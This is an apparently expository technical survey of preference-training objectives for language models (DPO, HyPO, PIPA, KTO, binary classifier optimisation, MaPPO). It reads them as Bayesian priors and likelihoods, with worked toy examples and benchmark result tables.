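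Reversing the sign of the entropy bonus, so that it rewards low entropy, prevented the failure in the 1-billion-parameter model at weights of 0.05 and 0.1, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Çağatan and Akgün explain that the KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back to the reference model, whereas the entropy bonus grows as answers become less likely. In Bayesian terms, the entropy bonus pulls the policy towards a prior of random text.

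The study's more than 40 runs used one random seed each, so chance may partly explain why only the middle size failed at the lower rate. Chance is less likely to explain the broad contrast with KL-regularised training, which is much larger. SimPO itself avoids the worst of these failures because it trains on a fixed set of fluent answers, but a 1-billion model trained with it at $10^{-6}$ still overoptimised at every margin. The model did well at $2\times10^{-7}$. When the prior carries no information about language, training has to rely on the dataset and a low learning rate instead.

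### Several reference models

A developer with several good models might want to use all of them. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) works out the exact optimum when the objective penalises a weighted sum of KL divergences, one for each reference model $\pi_i$ with weight $\alpha_i$. With the usual reverse divergence, the sum acts like a single penalty towards the normalised geometric mean,

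$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

With the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)$, the weighted average $\sum_i\alpha_i\pi_i(y)$ takes its place. In the toy case, add a second reference model that considers the best answer very unlikely, and give both models equal weight:

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
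| Second reference model | 0.698 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Geometric mean | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum, reverse KL, $\beta=1$ | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Optimum, forward KL, $\beta=1$ | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Under the geometric mean, a single model can all but rule out an answer by giving it a probability near zero. The paper improves on an earlier approximation that uses a harmonic mean, which would give the best answer a prior probability of only 0.4 per cent.

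Under Bayes' rule, someone who is unsure which of two priors is right should average them and then multiply by the likelihood. Neither objective does this. The reverse version multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ but pools the models geometrically. The forward version averages the models, but its optimum, $\beta\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, is not a Bayesian update. Here $\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the average and $\lambda$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Following Bayes' rule would give the best answer a probability of 0.35.

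One attraction of geometric pooling for a Bayesian is that updating each reference model on the rewards and then pooling gives the same policy as pooling first and then updating. The weights $\alpha_i$ remain free choices, and the paper is purely theoretical, so it does not test them on language models.

### Before or after distillation

Developers often produce small models by distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. They can do preference training before or after distillation. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that the order matters because distillation prunes rare behaviour, so a distilled reference model gives some good answers almost no probability.

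Cha and Cho's first experiment uses points on a plane instead of language. The true distribution has eight clusters, the large model covers six of them, and the distilled model covers three or four. The reward favours one cluster. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds and three training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO). Aligning the large model before distilling it gave higher rewards, more points near the target and less variation between seeds. The large model started with more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model.

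The second experiment used SmolLM2 language models, with three seeds. A model with 360 million parameters served as the broad reference and one with 135 million as the distilled reference. Aligning first and distilling second again gave higher rewards, with both PPO and DPO. The references differed in both size and coverage, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The target was a model trained on the larger model's most probable text, which makes this a weak test of whether training can recover rare behaviour.

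Under the Bayesian formula, no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero. Small probabilities are much less of a problem for the exact posterior. For a behaviour to go from one in a thousand to one in two, its reward must exceed the alternatives' by $6.9\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ this is a gap of 0.69, which corresponds to winning two comparisons in three. Starting from one in a million requires a gap of only 1.4. But a training run that samples 100,000 answers would probably never produce a behaviour that rare, so could not reward it. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing the posterior from computing it, and much of the damage from distillation seems to come from how the posterior is computed.

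### A reference that disagrees with the labels

For DPO, a further reason Cha and Cho give is that the gradient vanishes when the reference model assigns the preferred answer a much lower probability than the rejected one. This is not true at the start of training, when every pair has the same gradient weight of one half. The weight shrinks only as the policy moves away from the reference.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call that later stage premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. Let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under the reference model, and $\Delta_\theta$ the same quantity under the policy. In their example, $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\theta=-1$. The policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but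 the pair's weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. With $\beta=0.1$, the same fall in weight would require margins ten times as large, which are not unusual for whole answers.

Such disagreement is common. Yuan and colleagues measured $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ on UltraFeedback with three reference models based on Llama-3-8B, and it was negative for about 45 per cent of the pairs even under a model already trained with SimPO. Length and wording probably explain part of this, because the probability of an exact text falls with every additional word, however good the text is.

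Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero wherever it is negative:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big).$$

In the example, the weight becomes 0.73 instead of 0.12. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO on general instruction-following benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, with Mistral and Llama 3 models.

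If the reference model is a prior, premature satisfaction should occur. In the example, the prior odds are $e^{-3}$ and the policy has raised them by a factor of $e^{2}$, which is the right amount if labellers prefer the answer 88 per cent of the time. The posterior odds of $e^{-1}$ still favour the rejected answer because the prior strongly favoured it. Someone who objects to this result is objecting to the prior, and has reason to replace it or to lower $\beta$.

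HyPO instead applies the prior to some pairs and not others, depending on which answer won. This violates the second working criterion. It also breaks the probability model, because the probabilities of the two possible outcomes of a comparison no longer always sum to 1. In the example, they are 0.88 and 0.12 under DPO, but 0.27 and 0.12 under HyPO, which sum to 0.39. The large gain on benchmarks came from a loss that uses the reference model as a prior only when that model favours the answer the labeller chose.

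## Can DPO and KTO be derived from assumptions about good and bad answers?

The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty takes the reward as given. Another group of derivations starts instead with a model of how the labels arose, and treats the trained policy as a statistical estimate. The most ambitious is PIPA (prior-informed preference alignment), in which Li, Wang and Liu present DPO and KTO as special cases of one probabilistic model of good and bad answers. Its predecessor treats comparisons as evidence about a probability distribution that describes the labeller's preferences.

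### Preferences as evidence about a distribution

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a labeller has an implicit preference distribution $p^*(y)$ over answers and chooses between two answers in proportion to it:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2) = \frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_1)+p^*(y_2)}.$$

Psychologists call this the Luce choice rule, and it is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model with $\log p^*$ as the reward. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons covering every pair of answers, ordinary reward-model training recovers $\log p^*$ up to a constant. A developer could therefore skip the reward model and fit a language model directly to the comparisons, so that the policy becomes $p^*$.

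DPO corresponds to a different rule, in which the labeller compares $\beta\log(p^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ for the two answers. Such a labeller favours answers that are more probable under their own taste than under the reference model. DPO recovers $p^*$ if labellers behave this way, but if they follow the Luce rule, the same loss gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$.

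Suppose three answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A beats B in 80 per cent of comparisons, B beats C in 90 per cent, and $\beta=1$. DPO's optimum is 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01. Under the first rule, this optimum is the labeller's own distribution. Under the Luce rule, the labeller's distribution is 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the optimum is that distribution multiplied by the reference probabilities and normalised. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which reading is right.

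Assuming the wrong rule for how labellers choose can cause obvious errors. The Luce rule favours short sentences because a sentence's probability shrinks with every token. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a labeller using a model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the Luce rule, this labeller still preferred short sentences to long ones 97 per cent of the time. Dividing each log-probability by the sentence's length reduced this to 5 per cent. In another test, half of the preferences came from a simulated labeller who liked short sentences and half from one who liked long ones. A model trained as if there were a single labeller often wrote sentences of medium length, which suited neither labeller.

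This approach specifies what the comparisons estimate, but it still needs a constraint. For example, *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a later paper in the same vein, derives a maximum-likelihood objective from the Bradley-Terry model and then adds a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, which does not come from the derivation.

### A joint model of answers and labels

Li and colleagues replace the labeller's taste with a label. Each record holds a prompt, an answer $y$ and its good-or-bad label $c$. The aim is to estimate $p(y\mid c=1)$, the distribution of good answers, and to use it as the policy. (Every distribution here also depends on the prompt.)

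The log-probability of a record splits into two parts:

$$\log p(y,c) = \log p(c) + \log p(y\mid c).$$

A bad answer contributes the factors $p(c=0)$ and $p(y\mid c=0)$ to the likelihood. Neither factor contains $p(y\mid c=1)$, the distribution of good answers, so if the two conditional distributions can vary independently, bad answers provide no information about good ones. Maximum-likelihood estimation of $p(y\mid c=1)$ is then supervised fine-tuning on the good answers alone.

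If we assume an overall distribution of answers, however, we can work out the distribution of good answers without seeing any. Suppose that 43 per cent of the answers to a prompt are bad, and that A, B and C make up 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42 of the bad ones. They then account for 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18 of all answers. If the overall distribution is 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the good answers must account for the remaining 0.40, 0.15 and 0.02. Dividing these by their total of 0.57 gives the distribution of good answers, which is 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04.

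### PIPA-M and PIPA-N

Write $f(y)$ for the policy $p(y\mid c=1)$, $g$ for the class prior $p(c=1)$, and $p_0(y)$ for a frozen language model. PIPA-M, where M stands for "marginal", assumes that $p_0$ is the distribution of all answers, good and bad together. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(c=1\mid y) = \frac{f(y)\,g}{p_0(y)}.$$

PIPA-N, where N stands for "negative", assumes that $p_0$ is the distribution of bad answers:

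$$p(c=1\mid y) = \frac{f(y)\,g}{f(y)\,g + p_0(y)\,(1-g)}.$$

In both versions, training adjusts $f$ and $g$ to maximise the average log-probability of the observed labels.

Suppose the frozen model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their probabilities of being good, based on the labels, are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Under PIPA-M, the policy is proportional to $p_0$ times the probability of being good, which gives 0.40, 0.15 and 0.02 before normalisation. Under PIPA-N, it is proportional to $p_0$ times the odds of being good. The odds are 4, 1 and 1/9, so the products are 2.00, 0.30 and 0.02.

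| | A | B | C | Class prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, PIPA-M | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Policy, PIPA-N | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Bad answers, PIPA-M | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | |
| Bad answers, PIPA-N | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| All answers, PIPA-M | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| All answers, PIPA-N | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | |

Both versions reproduce the chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 exactly, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. The frequencies of the answers could be, since a dataset containing the three answers in proportions of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would be consistent with PIPA-M but not with PIPA-N. But the loss depends only on the probability of each label given its answer, so it doesn't use this evidence.

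Leaving out the frequencies makes no difference for PIPA-M, as Li and colleagues point out, because the assumption already fixes them. It makes a large difference for PIPA-N, where the full log-probability of a record is $\log g + \log f(y)$ for a good answer and $\log(1-g) + \log p_0(y)$ for a bad one. The second expression does not contain $f$, so full maximum likelihood would again reduce to supervised fine-tuning, with the bad answers affecting only the class prior. The link between good and bad answers in PIPA-N comes from the decision to model labels given answers, and the assumption alone does not create it.

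That decision is defensible when developers select answers by a search or a filter, because the frequencies then reflect the selection. However, it means one cannot call PIPA-N the best use of the data under its own assumption. Li and colleagues claim this statistical optimality only for PIPA-M.

### DPO as a guess about which answer is good

To obtain DPO, take one good answer from $f$ and one bad answer from $p_0$, and shuffle them. Someone who sees only the two texts has to say which is the good one. The two possible orders are equally likely beforehand, so the probability that it is $y_1$ is

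$$\frac{f(y_1)\,p_0(y_2)}{f(y_1)\,p_0(y_2) + p_0(y_1)\,f(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{f(y_1)}{p_0(y_1)} - \log\frac{f(y_2)}{p_0(y_2)}\right).$$

The negative logarithm of this probability is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and $p_0$ as the reference model. Here the logistic form follows from Bayes' rule, whereas the original derivation assumes it by adopting the Bradley-Terry model.

Li and colleagues conclude that DPO combines the assumption of PIPA-N with a class prior of one half. Calling the one half a class prior is misleading, because in their theorem it is the chance that the first answer drawn is the good one, which shuffling guarantees. If a developer instead draws answers independently and keeps only the pairs in which exactly one is good, the class prior $g$ contributes the same factor, $g(1-g)$, to the probability of each order and cancels. The loss therefore doesn't depend on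 the share of all answers that are good.

The theorem also leaves out $\beta$. With a general $\beta$, the policy that minimises the loss is proportional to $p_0(y)$ times the odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, so it is no longer the distribution of good answers. In the example, $\beta=0.1$ would give B and C a combined probability of about six in ten million. Li and colleagues ran their DPO and KTO baselines at $\beta=0.1$, so their theorems do not describe those baselines.

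Preference data are also seldom designed to pair a good answer with a bad one. In the printer example from Lan and colleagues, both answers were correct, and the joint model cannot represent such a pair. The model fits much better in mathematics, where a developer can check the final result and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

### KTO and the KL-based class prior

KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived it from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value uncertain gains and losses. According to this theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, react less strongly to changes farther from that point, and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In experiments with money, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

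KTO assigns a value to each answer and maximises the average:

$$v(y) = \begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta(h(y) - z)\big) & \text{if the answer is good,}\\ \sigma\big(\beta(z - h(y))\big) & \text{if it is bad,}\end{cases}\qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The reference point $z$ is $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, held constant at each update. Sampling from the policy to compute it would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch, average the log-ratios and replace a negative average with zero.

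KTO's formula keeps little of the psychology behind it. It uses the logistic function instead of Kahneman and Tversky's curve, which made training numerically unstable. Good and bad answers have equal weight by default, so there is no loss aversion. When the two groups differ in size, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, a range they found by experiment. For most benchmarks, they therefore advise weighting good answers more heavily, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

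PIPA-N offers another way to read the formula. Its log-odds of a good answer are

$$\log\frac{f(y)}{p_0(y)} - \log\frac{1-g}{g}.$$

With $\beta=1$, this matches KTO if the last term equals $z$, which means that the class prior is $g = 1/(1+e^{z})$. Li and colleagues call this a "heuristic assumption". It is a strange one, because this prior changes as the policy moves away from its starting point, while the share of good answers in a dataset does not. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so $z=0$ and the prior implies that half of all answers are good. That share falls to 12 per cent when $z$ reaches 2 and to 0.7 per cent when it reaches 5.

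KTO also maximises the probability of the observed label, whereas PIPA-N maximises its logarithm. If an answer is good 80 per cent of the time, a model that predicts 0.8 gives the observed label an average probability of $0.8^2+0.2^2$, or 0.68, while a model that predicts 1 gives it 0.80. Maximising the probability therefore rewards overconfidence, while the average log-probability is highest when the model predicts the true value of 0.8. In the three-answer example, with $z$ held fixed, KTO's optimum puts all the probability on A.

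Ethayarajh and colleagues see the same property as a benefit. Because the logistic function is flat at extreme log-ratios, a mislabelled answer with an extreme log-ratio has almost no influence on a KTO update. Their experiments support this design. After training Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback, KTO scored 53.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, against 40.0 for DPO. Taking the logarithm of the value, which turns KTO into a proper likelihood, reduced its score to 42.5, while removing the reference point reduced it only to 49.5.

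### Three origins for one offset

The term subtracted from the log-ratio could also come from tightening a bound on the DPO loss. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train a classifier whose log-odds of "good" are the implicit reward minus an offset $\delta$. They prove that for any $\delta$, the classifier's loss on a preferred and a rejected answer is an upper bound on the DPO loss for that pair. The bound is tightest when $\delta$ is the midpoint of the pair's two implicit rewards. In training, they use the midpoint between the average implicit reward of all good answers and that of all bad answers.

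Bayes' rule would set the offset to $\log((1-g)/g)$, so every choice of offset implies a class prior. The table applies the three rules to PIPA-N's policy in the example, with $\beta=1$ and answers in the proportions that PIPA-N assumes.

| Method | How it sets the offset | Offset | Implied class prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | KL divergence from the reference model | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Binary classifier optimisation | Midpoint of average implicit rewards | −0.13 | 0.53 |
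| PIPA-N | Learned from the labels | −0.84 | 0.70 |

Only the last row matches the share of good answers in the example. Jung and colleagues did find that their offset improved results. The classifier did worse than DPO on two preference datasets without the offset, but outperformed DPO in some combinations of model and dataset when they added it.

Jung and colleagues also estimate the class prior separately, to correct for differences between the prompts that get good answers and those that get bad ones. If a model writes well but codes badly, most of its good answers will be to writing prompts and most of its bad answers to coding prompts. They fit a small classifier that predicts from the prompt alone whether the feedback was good, and use its odds to reweight the bad answers. After reweighting, good and bad answers have equal total weight for each prompt, so the class prior is one half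 by construction and doesn't have to be assumed.

### The learned class prior

Li and colleagues predict $g$ with a network that shares all its layers with the policy except for a small output head, which adds less than 1 per cent more parameters. They also apply the formulas to each token instead of the whole answer. At each position, $g$ is the probability that the next token belongs to a good step, given the text so far, and $f$ and $p_0$ are next-token probabilities.

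Learning the class prior removes an arbitrary assumption, but it can leave the overall scale of the recorded answers' probabilities undetermined, as the DPO loss does. In both PIPA formulas, the policy and the class prior appear only as a product, $f(y)\,g$ in one and $f(y)\,g/(1-g)$ in the other, so multiplying all the recorded answers' probabilities by a constant and adjusting $g$ to compensate leaves the loss unchanged. The policy is unique in the three-answer example only because the labels cover every possible answer.

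When only two answers out of an enormous number are recorded, the labels again do not determine the overall level of the policy's probabilities. If the two answers have reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, as in the running example, and chances of being good of 0.8 and 0.1, PIPA-N fits the labels with a class prior of 0.5 and policy probabilities of 0.08 and 0.0011. It fits them equally well with a class prior of 0.99 and policy probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.00001. In the second fit, even the better answer's probability is 96 per cent below its reference value.

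PIPA-M does better here because its probability model limits likelihood displacement without any added penalty. Since $g$ cannot exceed 1, $f(y)$ must be at least $p_0(y)$ times the answer's chance of being good, so the first answer's probability cannot fall below 0.016. Applying the formula to each token weakens this limit, because the per-token limits multiply. If every token in a 300-token answer has a fitted chance of 0.8, the answer's probability could still fall by a factor of about $10^{29}$.

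Li and colleagues observed displacement in their DPO runs, where the implicit reward of correct solutions fell. They suggest that incorrect solutions often contain correct steps, so lowering the probability of the whole solution also lowers the probability of similar text in correct solutions. When they used step labels to avoid penalising the correct steps in incorrect solutions, the implicit reward of correct solutions rose. They do not plot this reward for either version of PIPA.

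### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Li and colleagues trained two models, Deepseek-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on AlphaMath, a public dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They first fine-tuned each model on the correct solutions for three passes, then ran one pass of preference training with each method, choosing the best of three learning rates. For paired data, they matched each correct solution with an incorrect one and discarded the rest. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training with one label per solution.

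| Data | Method | GSM8K, Deepseek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, Deepseek | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | DPO | 68.39 | 67.17 | 46.94 | 47.78 |
| Paired | IPO | 69.14 | 72.33 | 46.94 | 49.96 |
| Paired | KTO | 76.72 | 62.47 | 47.38 | 46.53 |
| Paired | PIPA-M | 79.08 | 73.77 | 50.82 | 51.60 |
| Paired | PIPA-N | 80.29 | 70.89 | 52.32 | 47.26 |
| Unpaired | KTO | 76.04 | 64.44 | 46.72 | 47.08 |
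| Unpaired | PIPA-M | 79.08 | 74.75 | 51.04 | 52.78 |
| Unpaired | PIPA-N | 80.97 | 74.22 | 52.22 | 52.00 |

PIPA-M outperformed every baseline in all eight comparisons. PIPA-N did so in six. In the other two, which used Qwen and paired data, it fell behind IPO on both benchmarks and behind DPO on MATH. In the same setting, PIPA-M led DPO by 6.6 points on GSM8K but IPO by only 1.4. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so sampling error alone is about one percentage point, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

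PIPA-N tended to do better with Deepseek, which is related to the models that generated the dataset's solutions, and PIPA-M tended to do better with Qwen. Li and colleagues recommend trying both, which is sensible but means choosing an assumption about the distribution of answers by its benchmark score.

PIPA tested the learned class prior by fixing it at 0.5 for every token. The score fell from 78.24 to 73.54 on GSM8K and from 51.82 to 47.92 on MATH. Sampling error is unlikely to explain drops this large. The original scores match those of PIPA-M with Deepseek, unpaired data and step labels, so the test does not directly concern PIPA-N's assumptions, which are the ones behind DPO and KTO. With a class prior of 0.5, PIPA-M's assumption also does not allow any token's probability to more than double, and this limit could itself harm training.

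PIPA-N adds a logarithm, a learned class prior and labels on each token to KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the logarithm harmful in their setting, so one of the other changes may account for most of the gain, or the logarithm may only work with a suitable class prior. An experiment that added the changes one at a time could test these explanations.

### Where the derivation gives way

PIPA meets the first working criterion because it specifies how answers and labels arise together. However, its "prior" is an equality constraint. A Bayesian prior would spread probability over many possible distributions of answers, and data would then update it. PIPA-M instead fixes the overall distribution of answers at $p_0$, regardless of the data.

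One could soften the constraint by treating $p_0$ as the proportions of a set of imaginary answers, which are combined with the real ones. With 100 imaginary answers in the proportions 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and 900 real answers in the proportions 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, the estimate would be 0.725, 0.192 and 0.083. A developer who trusted the frozen model more would use more imaginary answers. This prior needs a likelihood that includes the frequencies of the answers, which PIPA's loss leaves out.

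A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues use the fine-tuned model as $p_0$, and they trained that model only on correct solutions. PIPA-N therefore assumes that incorrect solutions follow the distribution of a model trained on correct ones. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) does the reverse by using rejected answers to represent the reference distribution. PIPA's choice of $p_0$ also violates the second criterion, because the labels are used first to select the data for $p_0$ and then again in the likelihood.

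Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned model is not the ideal choice, and they tried more faithful ones. For PIPA-M, they trained the released Deepseek model on correct and incorrect solutions together, and for PIPA-N, they trained it on incorrect solutions alone.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PIPA-M, usual model | 78.24 | 51.82 |
| PIPA-M, more faithful model | 77.86 | 50.60 |
| PIPA-N, usual model | 79.98 | 52.78 |
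| PIPA-N, more faithful model | 79.83 | 50.84 |

None of the scores improved. Li and colleagues suggest that three passes over the data were too few to learn these distributions well. Another possibility is that $p_0$ is useful mainly as the policy's starting point. With the usual choice, $f$ and $p_0$ are identical at first, so every log-ratio begins at zero and measures only what preference training has changed. $p_0$ would then work like the reference model in DPO, and the accuracy of the assumption would matter little.

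PIPA-M has a technical flaw as well. The product $f(y)\,g$ must not exceed $p_0(y)$, or the formula gives a probability above 1. Li and colleagues propose to guarantee this by setting

$$g = \min\!\left(g_0,\; \frac{p_0(y)}{f(y)}\right),$$

where $g_0$ is the network's unrestricted output. But a class prior applies before anyone sees the answer, so it cannot depend on $y$. With the PIPA-M policy from the example and $g_0=0.9$, the formula gives a class prior of 0.71 if the answer is A and 0.9 if it is B or C. The good answers then have the distribution 0.65, 0.31 and 0.04, which no longer matches the policy of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04.

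A valid bound would use the smallest ratio over all possible answers. Nobody can compute this ratio for whole answers, but it is computable for single tokens because both models output a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues report that violations are rare, and they clip the fitted probability instead. The conference version caps it at $1-10^{-6}$ for bad tokens, and another version caps it at $1-10^{-10}$. An ordinary clip passes no gradient beyond the cap, so a bad token that the model scores as almost certainly good produces a large loss but no correction.

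Going from answers to tokens requires one more assumption. Li and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the token labels, on the grounds that the text so far determines whether each token is correct. This is reasonable when individual steps are labelled. When only the whole solution has a label, they copy it to every token, so a solution that goes wrong in its last line is marked bad from its first word, which the text up to that point cannot determine. Multiplying the probabilities also counts one judgement of a 300-token solution as 300 separate observations, so a long solution gets more weight than a short one although each was judged only once.

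## Can a reward model supply the prior?

PIPA and KTO divide answers into good and bad, so neither can represent a pair in which both answers are good and one is slightly better. Lan and colleagues designed MaPPO (maximum a posteriori preference optimisation) for such pairs. Their example is the printer question, whose two correct answers scored 0.95 and 0.91. The DPO loss uses only the order of the two answers. A pre-trained reward model also indicates how close they are in quality, and it exists before preference training starts, so it is a natural source for a reward prior.

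### From the score gap to the loss

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two scores, here 0.04. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and so does the gap. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the unknown rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. MaPPO's loss follows from the prior

$$p(r_w, r_l) = \frac{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}{e^{r_w}+e^{\Delta r_l}}.$$

The Bradley-Terry likelihood of the label is $e^{r_w}/(e^{r_w}+e^{r_l})$. Its denominator cancels the prior's numerator, so the product is

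$$\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{\Delta r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - \Delta r_l).$$

Taking the negative logarithm and replacing each reward with the implicit reward gives

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \Delta\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

This is the DPO loss with the rejected answer's term multiplied by the score gap.

For example, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the likelihood is 0.62, the prior is 1.17 and their product is 0.73, which equals $\sigma(1-0.02)$. The paper prints the prior with its numerator and denominator exchanged, which would give a product of 0.53 and would not lead to the loss that Lan and colleagues use.

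When the gap is 1, MaPPO is identical to DPO. When the gap is 0, the rejected answer drops out of the loss and the model only learns to imitate the preferred one. An earlier version of the paper calls this case equivalent to supervised fine-tuning. The equivalence is exact for a single pair, but across many pairs the logistic function gives less weight to answers whose probability has already risen.

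### Experiments with MaPPO

Lan and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt from the model being trained and scored them with an off-the-shelf reward model. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and calculated the gap from the same scores. In the offline setting, all answers came from the initial model. In the iterative setting, they split the prompts into three parts and sampled new answers before each round. They used $\beta=0.1$ throughout.

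The table shows the offline results as win rates in per cent, with the AlpacaEval figures corrected for length. For Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the answers to 500 technical problems with those of an early GPT-4.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.71 | 19.35 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.16 | 26.68 | 29.2 | 35.1 |
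| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.01 | 38.24 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.24 | 30.56 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.48 | 28.37 | 22.4 | 29.5 |

MaPPO did better in every comparison in this table. The paper's headline gain of 94.3 per cent on AlpacaEval is the relative increase in the iterative Mistral run's win rate, which rose from 17.11 to 33.28. MaPPO also reduced the damage that preference training did to other abilities. On the GSM8K word problems, DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81.7 to 71.3, while MaPPO lowered it only to 80.1.

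Some scores fell slightly. In the iterative setting, Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 36.6 to 35.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.10 to 8.01 on MT-Bench. Adding the scaling to SimPO improved both win rates but lowered MT-Bench from 9.02 to 8.94. Lan and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench drops to scores that were already near the achievable maximum.

MaPPO's advantage was smaller in direct comparisons than on the benchmarks. When GPT-4.1 compared answers from the two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, MaPPO won 52.9 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 points. For three other sizes of Qwen, it won between 52.7 and 53.7 per cent of the time. Human raters preferred MaPPO more clearly. On 1,000 prompts with five raters each, it won 59.4 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points.

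### Does the scaling help near-ties?

Lan and colleagues also tested the mechanism itself. They grouped held-out pairs by score gap and measured how each preferred answer's log-probability per token changed during training.

| Score gap | Preferred answers that lost probability, DPO (%) | MaPPO (%) | Average change, DPO | Average change, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 78.2 | 23.0 | −0.183 | +0.030 |
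| 0.1 to 0.3 | 57.0 | 15.6 | −0.156 | −0.008 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 11.3 | 8.4 | −0.126 | −0.050 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6.5 | 4.5 | −0.091 | −0.085 |

The benefit is concentrated in the group with the smallest gaps, as expected from the method. At the start of training, the scaling removed 94.4 per cent of the push against the rejected answer in that group, and 23.5 per cent in the group with the largest gaps. This is good evidence that MaPPO reduces likelihood displacement by weakening that push.

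The last row is odd, though. If only 6.5 per cent of the preferred answers lost probability under DPO and the average change was still −0.091, those few must have lost at least 1.4 nats per token on average. That fall is very large, so a few extreme answers may dominate the averages.

MaPPO doesn't protect the rejected answer of a near-tie to the same degree. In the printer example, the preferred answer became more likely, but the log-probability of the rejected answer, which was also correct, fell from −43.4 to −321.1. The rejected answer's term in the loss had only 4 per cent of the usual weight, so most of this fall probably came from updates on other pairs. Lan and colleagues criticise DPO for failing to raise the probability of high-quality answers, but MaPPO also failed to raise the probability of this one.

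### The prior depends on the label

The results show that the scaling works, but not that the scaling factor comes from a prior. A prior over two rewards should be the same whichever answer the labeller later chooses. MaPPO's formula multiplies only the rejected answer's reward by $\Delta$, so its prior depends on the label, which violates the second working criterion.

The probabilities of the two possible labels also don't add up to 1. With rewards of 1 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.73 if the first answer wins. If the second wins by the same gap, it gives $\sigma(0.5-0.04)$, or 0.61. The total is 1.34, so reading the loss as a modified likelihood doesn't make the derivation work either.

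In the experiments, the prior and the data come from the same source. The reward model scored both answers, the order of the scores became the label, and the difference between them became the prior. Because the scores determine the label, a Bayesian who already has the scores learns nothing from the label.

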